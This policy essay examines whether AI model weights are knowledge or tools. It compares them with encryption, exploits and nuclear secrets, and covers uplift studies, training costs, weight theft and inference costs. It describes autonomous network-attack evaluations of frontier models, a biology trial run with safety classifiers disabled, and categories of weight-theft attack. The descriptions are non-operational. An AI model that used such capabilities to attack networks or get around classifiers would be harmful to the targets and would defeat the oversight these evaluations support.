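During the encryption dispute, the same code could have a different legal status on paper than in electronic form. According to the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), export officials decided that Junger could send abroad a printed book chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained controlled software. Muffett predicted that people would print model weights on T-shirts by 2026. The prediction appears in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, a blog post that borrows Rozenshtein's title and calls his argument "poppycock".

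Printed at a thousand numbers to the page, the 4,192 weights of microgpt would fit in five pages, while those of Kimi K3 would need 2.8 billion pages, or 5.6 million volumes of 500 pages each. A reader of either printout would learn almost nothing about how to invent a name or answer a question. Printing code makes it slower to use, which may be a reason for officials to worry less about it, but it doesn't make unreadable code readable. A T-shirt covered in weights might still count as speech, but as a way of protesting that the law is foolish.

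A compiled cipher program is a more serious test of the claim that weights are tools whereas encryption was knowledge. As with weights, people can use the program without understanding how it works, and an ordinary reader would get nothing from the file. So the claim is true only of the published papers and, in part, of the source code. The software that banks and criminals ran was as much a tool as any model. However, the trial judge's defence of Bernstein's compiled code doesn't apply to weights. She could say that compiled code still contained the text of a program someone had written, but a weight file contains no such text.

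Some gun files contain a digital model of a part that still needs work before a printer can use it, while others are ready to print. Someone who receives a ready-to-print file doesn't need to know how a pistol works. Defense Distributed argued in its complaint that neither kind does anything automatically and that both are "mere information stores". Weights don't run themselves either, and need software and chips much as a gun file needs a printer and plastic. If dependence on other equipment made a file information rather than a tool, compiled programs would be information too. The Third Circuit did not settle the point, because Defense Distributed did not explain in its complaint what the files were or how people used them.

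Weights could become more readable. Interpretability researchers try to work out what each part of a model's internals does, and Rozenshtein concedes that sophisticated computational analysis can reveal something about a model. Mark and Scher think the field still mostly doesn't understand how models work inside. If the research succeeded, and experts could read a large model's weights the way the taxi firm's customers can read its two, Rozenshtein's third premise would fail. The second could survive, since most people would still download weights to run them, but researchers might begin to exchange annotated weights as cryptographers exchanged source code. Weights would then have both properties in the table, and judges would probably have to treat them as they treat source code, even though people could still use the file without reading it.

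### Weights that contain a secret

People can learn from a model's weights by running the model and asking it questions, as well as by reading the weights themselves. This matters if the training data included information that the law forbids anyone to communicate. If the model has memorised that information, its weight file contains the information as well as being a tool.

Lawyers call weapons information "born secret" if the US Atomic Energy Act makes it secret by default. In *AI "Born Secret"*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University suggest that a model might be born secret if its weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve. The restriction might apply to the whole file or only to the weights responsible for that information. If a developer can stop the model from communicating the information, perhaps only its outputs would be secret. On this view,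 it could be legal to run a closed model with filters but illegal to publish its weights.

The main precedent is an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works, which *The Progressive* planned to publish in 1979. Howard Morland had put it together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together, and a judge stopped publication. No higher court ruled on the case. Mark and Scher explain that the government dropped it after a newspaper printed a letter about how to develop the bomb.

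Language models also combine facts from many public sources. Zhang and Henderson therefore think courts might well treat a model's bomb-making instructions as restricted data, even if each fact in them was public. This follows from the government's argument in 1979, but a single trial judge's order is weak evidence of how another court would rule.

A model that has memorised a secret document and can repeat it differs from one that has learned enough ordinary physics to work the secret out. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using public information. The government classified the paper, but Phillips remained free even though he still knew the physics. A model that has memorised a design is like the paper, while a model that could produce one is more like Phillips. If the ability to work out a secret were enough to make a set of weights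 illegal, a sufficiently capable physics model would be born secret even if it had never produced any text about bombs.

Intent is a further difficulty. The Act punishes people who communicate restricted data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that others will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson observe that the judge in 1979 more or less assumed such reason to believe once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. They add that a developer's own warnings about nuclear risks could count as evidence of it. A company that tests its models and publishes the results would then face more legal risk than one that does no testing, which gives companies a reason not to test. They call for clear thresholds and official guidance on testing, especially for open-weight models. They also ask whether governments should still restrict information if ordinary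 models can reconstruct nuclear secrets, or concentrate instead on later steps towards a weapon.

When a model has memorised secrets, the distinction between knowledge and tools is less clear, but it still holds. Most of what a model can do doesn't depend on any particular classified fact, so a developer could in principle remove a secret document from the training data and still produce a useful model.

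### Nuclear secrets, genomes and exploits

Nuclear information differs sharply from weights. In 1940, physicists in America withheld a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. According to an official history quoted by Mark and Scher, the correct figure might have changed the German programme significantly. The figure was valuable only to people who understood reactor physics and had the means to act on it. Anyone who understood it could remember it, repeat it in conversation or measure it again.

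Nobody can memorise the weights of a model such as Kimi K3 or pass them on in conversation. A government can therefore restrict weights and still leave scientists free to talk and publish, which the atomic secrecy rules did not allow. Such a restriction burdens research less and is perhaps easier to enforce against people who would otherwise talk. But leaked weights are also more useful to a recipient who lacks expertise, because a technician with enough hardware can run a stolen model, whereas it takes a physicist to use a stolen reactor measurement. How much skill the model then gives the technician is a separate question.

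Genomes fall somewhere in between. A virus genome works without anyone understanding what each letter does, because the infected cell carries out the instructions. But someone first needs a laboratory to turn the data file into a physical virus.

Weights differ much less from exploit programs than from written instructions, because weights and exploits are both working capabilities. A written description of a software flaw is knowledge, but a finished exploit works for an attacker who couldn't have found the flaw and doesn't know why the exploit succeeds. DeCSS likewise unlocked films for people who had never heard of its cipher, and compiled encryption software also works for people who don't understand it. Anyone who expects restrictions on weights to work better than restrictions on these programs therefore needs another reason, and the most obvious candidate is the cost of producing a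 model.

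## How far weights supply the skill that written knowledge lacks

Anyone with enough hardware can run a stolen model, but they may not have the skill to use its answers. Earlier secrets often reached people who couldn't use them because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A spy could photograph a weapon's blueprint without learning how to machine plutonium. The evidence so far suggests that AI models have lowered this barrier a great deal for attacks on computers and much less for laboratory work, though some people expect models to remove it.

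### Copying the atomic bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so pass on in documents or computer files, according to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Tacit knowledge usually passes between people who work together, and it can die out if nobody practises it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge so much that a long enough break in designing them, perhaps two generations, would partly uninvent them. Later engineers would still have the drawings, but they would have to rediscover much of what the drawings leave out.

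The article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*, begins with the first atomic bomb. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new recruits at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, five lectures that already contained the essential idea. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, thought the rest would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The laboratory's first staffing plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. It grew partly because it had taken on plutonium purification, but also because tasks the physicists had considered routine engineering turned out to be hard.

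MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers were using computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines, but they said these programs did not contain everything they knew. They considered a prediction of a bomb's power "pretty good" if the test result came within 25 per cent of it. A newcomer with the right physics training needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and given up.

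Many of these people opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to claim that only testing could teach this skill. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that the skill mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to say that their programs were enough.

If drawings were sufficient, a country that had them should have finished sooner than the country that started with none.

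| Country | Help from an earlier design | Work began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Diagram and description from a spy at Los Alamos | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Manual compiled from memory by scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 |

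Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had to justify asking for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The British also meant to copy the American bomb, but changed the design twice. American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a detailed, tested design, and that Pakistan still took several years to master it.

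The dates are weaker evidence than they look. Each country had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, and production could account for much of the time. The countries also differed in money and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede both points, and they acknowledge that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which counts against the view that the skill is hard to pass on. They also can't rule out that a cruder bomb would take less skill, since every well-documented programme wanted a modern arsenal. Designing a bomb on paper probably takes even less. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how an American laboratory set three inexperienced physicists that task in the Nth Country Experiment. The history does support the claim that a stolen design saved a government less work than it had hoped, though determined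 governments still built the bomb.

### A cult with scientists and money

Small groups can't assemble thousands of engineers. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, was far better equipped than most small groups. It recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point. Its members killed 13 people by releasing sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, but its attempt to make biological weapons failed.

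*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the cult's difficulties in making biological and chemical weapons, drawing on interviews with important members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, written instructions help a would-be chemical attacker more than a biological one, but only if the chemical attacker has already trained as a chemist.

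One cult is a small sample, and its failures don't show how much a good adviser would have helped it, which is the question AI models raise.

### What a model adds to a manual

A model can explain a procedure as a manual does, but unlike a manual, it can also suggest what to change when the user describes a failed attempt or sends a photograph of it. If it has access to a computer, it can also do some tasks itself. People who claim that weights remove the old barrier, the lack of practical skill, rely on some mix of these abilities. Biosecurity specialists worry most about the interactive help, which might let a beginner learn laboratory skills without a teacher.

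If a model only gives advice, its user still has to acquire the skill, but not if the model does the task itself. This challenges the definition of tacit knowledge, which is supposed to be impossible to transfer in a computer file. A model learns from examples and practice without anyone having to put what it learns into words, yet anyone who downloads a copy of its weights gets the same ability without repeating the training.

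MacKenzie and Spinardi partly anticipated this. They wrote that the boundary between explicit and tacit knowledge moves as people build parts of a skill into machines, and they treated Iraq as a test. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought specialised machine tools, instruments and computer programs relevant to weapons, and its scientists searched the published literature thoroughly. Iraq still had no bomb. Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981 had set the programme back, but the programme's greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people. The machines worked well enough for their own tasks, but the Iraqis had to do everything else themselves.

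How much work a model leaves to its user depends on where the work is done. A model can carry out a network attack, which consists of typing commands and reading the results, but a person still has to do the laboratory work of making a virus.

### Attacks on computer networks

People have traditionally learned what to do after breaking into a network through experience. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test this skill in AI models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network with four sections and about 20 machines. The model starts on the network with no passwords and has to take data from a protected database, which requires 32 steps in sequence. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

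Each model works through a standard agent program, which passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. It can use ordinary security tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Nobody helps it, so the outcome depends on the model's skill, not the user's.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3, according to the Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, two equally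 able models could easily score three and six, so the ranking is less informative than the fact that both companies' models could finish.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of tests. That is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's model was unique, but not that models can do this work, and if anything it suggests that the skill is spreading.

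The simulated network is much easier to attack than a well-run company's. No security staff are watching it, it lacks common defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access, and says it can't tell how the model would do against good defences. The test also doesn't measure the skill of going unnoticed, which may be the one that human intruders find hardest to teach.

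The scores are for models whose weights Anthropic and OpenAI keep private. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an estimate that open models were only about six months behind the best closed ones. If an open model reaches the same level, its user gets both the attack tools and much of the experience needed to use them. Bomb designs never came with that experience, so their slow spread is little reassurance about open models. Even leaked exploits left attackers to do most of the planning.

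### A trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of laboratory work that they describe as the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone and without protocols, and their only teaching was safety training and a short course on using AI.

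The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample had come from.

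Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), against five without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so the difference is weak evidence that either group was better at the tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

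Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, though some benefit is more likely than none. The completion rate was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 individual steps the researchers tracked.

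The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet-only group. This difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Since more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, growing cells may require less tacit knowledge than experts assume. It was supposed to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people normally learn from a mentor.

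### Does the old barrier still hold?

The trial's low completion rates are reassuring to anyone who relies on laboratory work being difficult. Participants in the AI group had the best models of the time, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off, and more than nine in ten still failed. Using a model more didn't predict success at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

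The participants' work was easier than a real attacker's in several ways. They didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, their DNA task was simpler than the real one, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into a single project. But they worked without classifiers, as someone using downloaded weights would.

One argument that the trial is out of date is that most of its models came out in the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Participants also struggled with DNA assembly partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are failures of explicit knowledge rather than manual skill, and a better model can fix them. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems for biology that make fewer such errors, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate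 of the risk. They also expect people to get better at using models. Two in five participants in the AI group never sent a model a photograph, even though it could have examined images of their cells.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model can reliably do had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, models from the summer of 2025 would be badly out of date a year later. But a model can hack on its own, whereas a person has to carry out its laboratory advice, so its usefulness in the laboratory may not improve at the same speed.

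The argument that the trial's results are out of date is therefore convincing about the models' mistakes but weaker about the beginners' manual skill. It would be unwise to treat the 1.4 figure as current or to replace it with a guess based on test scores. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed before the trial predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the central tasks, about five times the share that did. A later trial with newer models would be much better evidence than the 1.4 figure or a guess.

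Experts who use a model may also be more of a concern than beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more out of a model because they can spot a bad answer and know what to ask next. Aum Shinrikyo's recruits were trained scientists working beyond their expertise. A model's advice might have helped them more than it would help an undergraduate, or less if what they lacked was practice. We can't learn which from a trial that excludes people with experience.

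Alexander is fairly relaxed about AI-assisted bioterrorism. He points out in Astral Codex Ten that most bioterrorists are bad at it, and that the median death toll among the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. He expects AI to double the effectiveness of such attacks before it multiplies it by a thousand, and thinks a small attack would therefore frighten governments into banning dangerous models in time to prevent a large one. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small one may happen in between. A ban also could not take back the copies of an open model that people already have.

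## Costly to create, cheap to copy

The first copy of an open model may cost its developer tens of millions of dollars, but each further copy costs only some disk space and an internet connection. Supporters of restriction emphasise the cost of development, because if few organisations can create a leading model, a government has few to watch. Opponents emphasise how cheap the copies are, and expect them to escape any restriction. Both sides are right about the cost they emphasise, but they tend to leave out the cost of running the model.

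### Creating, copying and using

The cost of creating something is what people spend to get the first working version, including what they spend on failed attempts. The cost of copying it is what people spend to make each additional copy. The cost of using it is what someone who has a copy must still spend to get a result.

| Item | Creating the first | Making another | Using one |
|---|---|---|---|
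| Nuclear weapon | Billions of dollars for plants, staff and tests | New plutonium or enriched uranium, and skilled machining | An aircraft or missile |
| Cipher program | One capable programmer's time | Almost nothing | An ordinary computer |
| Exploit | Days to months of expert work | Almost nothing | An ordinary computer and a target that still has the flaw |
| Film | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Almost nothing | A screen |
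| Frontier model | Tens of millions to billions of dollars | A large disk and a few hours | A server with at least eight of the best AI chips, bought or rented |

The bomb is the only item that is expensive to copy. A state that has built one needs more fissile material to build another, so inspectors who control the material also limit the size of the arsenal. Nothing comparable limits the number of copies of a cipher or a model. But the model is the only one of the four digital items that an ordinary computer can't run.

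### The size of Kimi K3

Moonshot stored most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each. If every weight took four bits, the file would be 1.4 terabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second, which many households can buy, would transfer it in about 3.1 hours.

The published file is about 11 per cent larger. The four-bit format stores an extra scaling factor for each block of weights, and the research firm SemiAnalysis lists several parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision, including the one that processes images. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips, gives the total as 1,560,936,091,448 bytes in 96 pieces. Transferring the file takes about 3.5 hours at the same speed, and it still fits on a two-terabyte drive. Hyperstack downloaded four complete copies in parallel in about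 32 minutes.

Other people have since made smaller versions. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* compresses most weights to about 2.5 bits each, which would reduce the file to roughly 0.9 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Its maker asks for donations because storing large models has become expensive, so copying isn't quite free for someone who hosts many of them, though it nearly is for someone who wants a single copy.

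### The price of the first copy

Moonshot has not published what Kimi K3 cost to train, and NVIDIA, the chip maker, lists the size of its training data as undisclosed. The computation used to train its predecessor, Kimi K2, is easier to estimate. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model uses 32 billion weights for each token and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradients. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

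Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimate assumes that a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that peak in pre-training and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, Kimi K2's pre-training took 2.4 to 5.6 million chip-hours and cost $3.6 million to $17 million.

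That range includes the $4.6 million that a source close to the project gave CNBC for K2 Thinking, a later version of the model (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the figure wasn't official. *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) quotes him saying the cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments make up a major part of it.

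Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, 3.25 times as many as K2. If it was trained on as many tokens as K2, its pre-training would have cost roughly $12 million to $54 million. This guess is probably low, since developers usually train larger models on more data.

The experiments that Yang mentioned can cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10 per cent went on final training runs for models it released. They also examined two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing on the stock exchange. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent over a year, and about 12 per cent of the $216 million that Z.ai spent. Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. But if Moonshot resembles them,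 it spent perhaps four to ten times as much on computing overall as on its final runs, not counting salaries. Other developers may also have borne part of the expense, if American officials are right that Moonshot trained on the outputs of American models, which Moonshot denies.

A rival who reads Moonshot's technical report can avoid repeating some of the company's failed experiments but must still pay for a training run. Someone who copies the weights needs neither the experiments nor the training run.

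### How few creators?

Training is expensive, so governments can list the organisations able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI computing, and require them to secure their weights or test a model before releasing it. Governments never had this advantage with encryption. A doctoral student wrote Snuffle and a teenager helped write DeCSS, so officials could not have listed everyone able to write such programs.

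The list of possible creators is longer than OpenAI's spending suggests, though. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research computing for a year, less than some Hollywood films cost. If that is enough to stay near the leading models, money alone won't keep the number of creators very small, and a regulator would also have to rely on shortages of skilled people and chips.

The government also needs authority over the creators. Washington can't order Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, to keep its weights private. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the White House considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their models. That would have restricted American users, who far outnumber creators and are much harder to monitor. So having few targets mainly helps the governments of countries where developers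 train their models, and it helps most before release.

### Theft and leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced the LLaMA family of models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download. Meta had vetted the applicants, but it took only one person with the weights to make them public. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer with early access leaked one of Mistral's models.

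Both companies had already given their weights to outsiders. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has to trust fewer people, so these leaks are better evidence of the risk of sharing weights selectively than of the risk of theft. The best-known study of theft, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), describes 38 ways to attack a developer. An attacker might steal an employee's password, exploit a flaw in the company's software, bribe or threaten someone on the staff, tamper with equipment before it arrives or get into the building. RAND proposes five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that might stop the most capable governments, so a company at the lower levels could still lose its weights to an intelligence agency.

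The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. If a company limited the data leaving its most sensitive servers to one megabit per second, copying out Kimi K3's weights would take about 145 days. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Rate limits would not stop the theft of an exploit or a cipher program, which can be a few kilobytes long. They are also weaker against a thief who compresses the weights first, as in the 2.5-bit version, and they don't stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

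A stolen weight file is worth far more to a thief than a stolen bomb, which can go off only once. The thief can use the file to serve any number of users, and can sell copies while keeping one. The developer may not notice the theft, because its own copy is still there.

### Copies can't be recalled

Once other people hold the weights, the developer can't take them back. NTIA therefore expects restrictions on availability to work best on models not yet widely released. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also stressed this loss of control on the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, according to GZERO Media. His company sells access to closed models and so benefits if customers distrust open ones, but he is right about the loss of control.

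Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that a user can keep running an old version of a model after its developer has discovered a serious vulnerability. Nobody can recall a leaked exploit either, but it loses value as people install the fix. A developer can improve the next version of a model, but that doesn't change the old one. People can fix any software flaws the old model finds, but not every kind of misuse has an equivalent remedy.

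A takedown can still make copies harder to find. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told NTIA that even material posted publicly is obscure by default and wide availability depends on the platforms that spread it. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. A government that acted against Kimi K3 could probably get it removed from the main download sites and from data centres within its jurisdiction, but people who already had the file would keep it and could pass it to others. Removal may be enough to limit casual misuse, but it would do little to stop a foreign army from using the model.

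### Films and stolen blueprints

AI is not the first technology to be expensive to create and cheap to copy. A film studio may spend $200 million on a film that people can copy for nothing, and software companies have been in the same position for decades.

But restrictions on weights won't necessarily fail as the studios' copy protection did, because a studio sells its film to millions of people, any of whom might copy it, while a developer of closed models doesn't give its customers the weights. Closed weights are more like software that companies run only on their own servers, such as the programs behind search engines. That software usually stays private, but in January 2023 somebody posted about 45 gigabytes of source code from Yandex, the Russian search company.

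Studios also have an easier goal than a government trying to keep a model from a particular foreign agency. Studios can make money while many people watch illegal copies, provided enough others pay, but the government fails if the agency gets a single copy. The history of film piracy is therefore discouraging for that goal. It is mildly encouraging for a government that only wants to reduce the number of amateurs using the model for fraud, because that government can also tolerate some leakage.

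Governments couldn't recall stolen nuclear secrets either, so irreversibility isn't peculiar to weights. Nothing the Americans did after 1945 could remove the bomb's design from Soviet files. But the Soviet Union needed years of further work after the theft, while Hyperstack had Kimi K3 running the day after its release. The chips needed to run weights are also a weaker obstacle than plutonium, because their owners can reuse them and rent them out by the hour.

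### Does the cost of running a model limit what a copy is worth?

Kimi K3 needs a lot of memory even though it uses only a small part of its weights for each token. The next token may need different specialised blocks, so all of them have to be in the chips' fast memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for running models, says the model can barely fit in a single server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200. Hyperstack used 32 H100s, which are older still, because splitting the weights across 16 would have put about 91 gibibytes on each chip, and each has only about 79 gibibytes of memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, but the model can run on fewer.

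Buying such hardware is beyond nearly all individuals. 快刀青衣 (2026) puts the price of 64 accelerators at more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million, in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, an article on whether a business should run its own copy. The accelerators would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home's electricity supply can provide. In *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, Raymond (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 of NVIDIA's H200 chips would be enough, at a cost of 100 to 200 million yen, or very roughly $1 million. He thinks this is unrealistic for a person but feasible for a company or research institute.

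Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour to rent, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. At that rate, a week of continuous use would cost about $10,750. Others may pay more, because Hyperstack has an interest in selling such rentals and this was its discounted rate for machines that it can reclaim at any time. Even at several times the price, a criminal group with modest funds could afford to rent the chips.

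The rented cluster would be poor value for a single user. Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens of output, so the $64 would buy about 4.3 million tokens there. To produce that many in an hour, a private copy would have to generate nearly 1,200 tokens per second. vLLM's best speed for one user is 370 tokens per second, on newer chips than Hyperstack's. The cluster breaks even only if it handles many tasks at once, and Hyperstack's logs show room for at most 49 simultaneous requests, totaling about 140,000 tokens of text.

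Most people who want to use a published model can avoid this problem by paying a company that hosts it. Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated attack on a company network. At Moonshot's prices, that many tokens would cost $30 if nearly all were text the server had recently processed, or $1,500 if all were new output. Kimi K3 might not be able to complete the attack, but the price wouldn't stop anyone from trying.

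A thief who has stolen unpublished weights can't so easily ask a reputable company to host them, so the cost of inference limits thieves more than it limits people who download an open model. This cost matters least for the thieves that developers fear most, since an intelligence agency that can break into a leading AI company can probably get 32 chips. The cost can still limit how many copies the agency runs at once, which would matter if it planned to attack thousands of targets at the same time.

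This limit also weakens over time, though more slowly than the overall fall in AI prices. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of that fall came from newer, smaller models that could do the same work, which don't make a stolen model cheaper to run. Its holder still benefits from falling hardware costs, which have dropped by about 30 per cent a year, according to the AI Index. At that rate, the $64 hour would cost about $11 after five years. Better software also helps. vLLM sped up Kimi K3 from 118 to 370 tokens per second for a single user by adding a small model that drafts several tokens for the large one to check.

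The hardware limit has nearly disappeared for smaller models. Gomes points to free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio, which let people run compressed open models on their own computers. They don't need anyone else's hardware, and no provider sees what they ask.

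## Why a trained model cannot be worked out by reasoning

The cost of training protects a model only if outsiders have no cheaper way to get the same thing. Governments often lost older secrets because outsiders worked them out from public information. Nobody can work out a large model's weights this way, which is a reason to expect secrecy to protect them for longer. But a rival may accept different weights that do the same job, and people can rediscover the ideas behind a model much as they rediscovered older secrets.

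### Three physicists and a library

*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes a widespread belief after the Second World War that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began testing whether a small country could design a bomb without being given that secret.

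David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in May 1964, working half-time, and Robert Selden joined them the following March. All three had received doctorates in physics that year or were about to, and their subjects were unrelated to weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden couldn't remember having heard of the type of bomb he went on to help design.

According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the physicists could read only unclassified material. They could assume that someone else would make any material they needed, in any shape. If they wanted an experiment or a calculation, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff wrote back with only the result. The goal was a bomb powerful enough that a few copies would give a small nation real influence abroad.

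The physicists chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it appealed to them more as a problem. They submitted their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of which went on writing reports. In April 1967 the laboratory worked out what exploding the device would do. The government blacked out most of the technical details before releasing the reports, but it acknowledges that the experiment succeeded.

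The experiment is good evidence that secrecy could not keep the basic design from trained physicists, but much weaker evidence that three people could build a bomb. The rules removed the problems of producing and shaping plutonium, and nobody made or exploded the device. Two Livermore physicists who checked the design with better computer programs disagreed with some of the figures and thought the designers' confidence in its power was unwarranted. The designers saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb without a test.

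Unlike the scientists of the 1940s, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of research published since then on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. So the experiment shows how easily people could rediscover the design in 1966, when much of the relevant physics was public, but not how easily they could have done so in 1942.

### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

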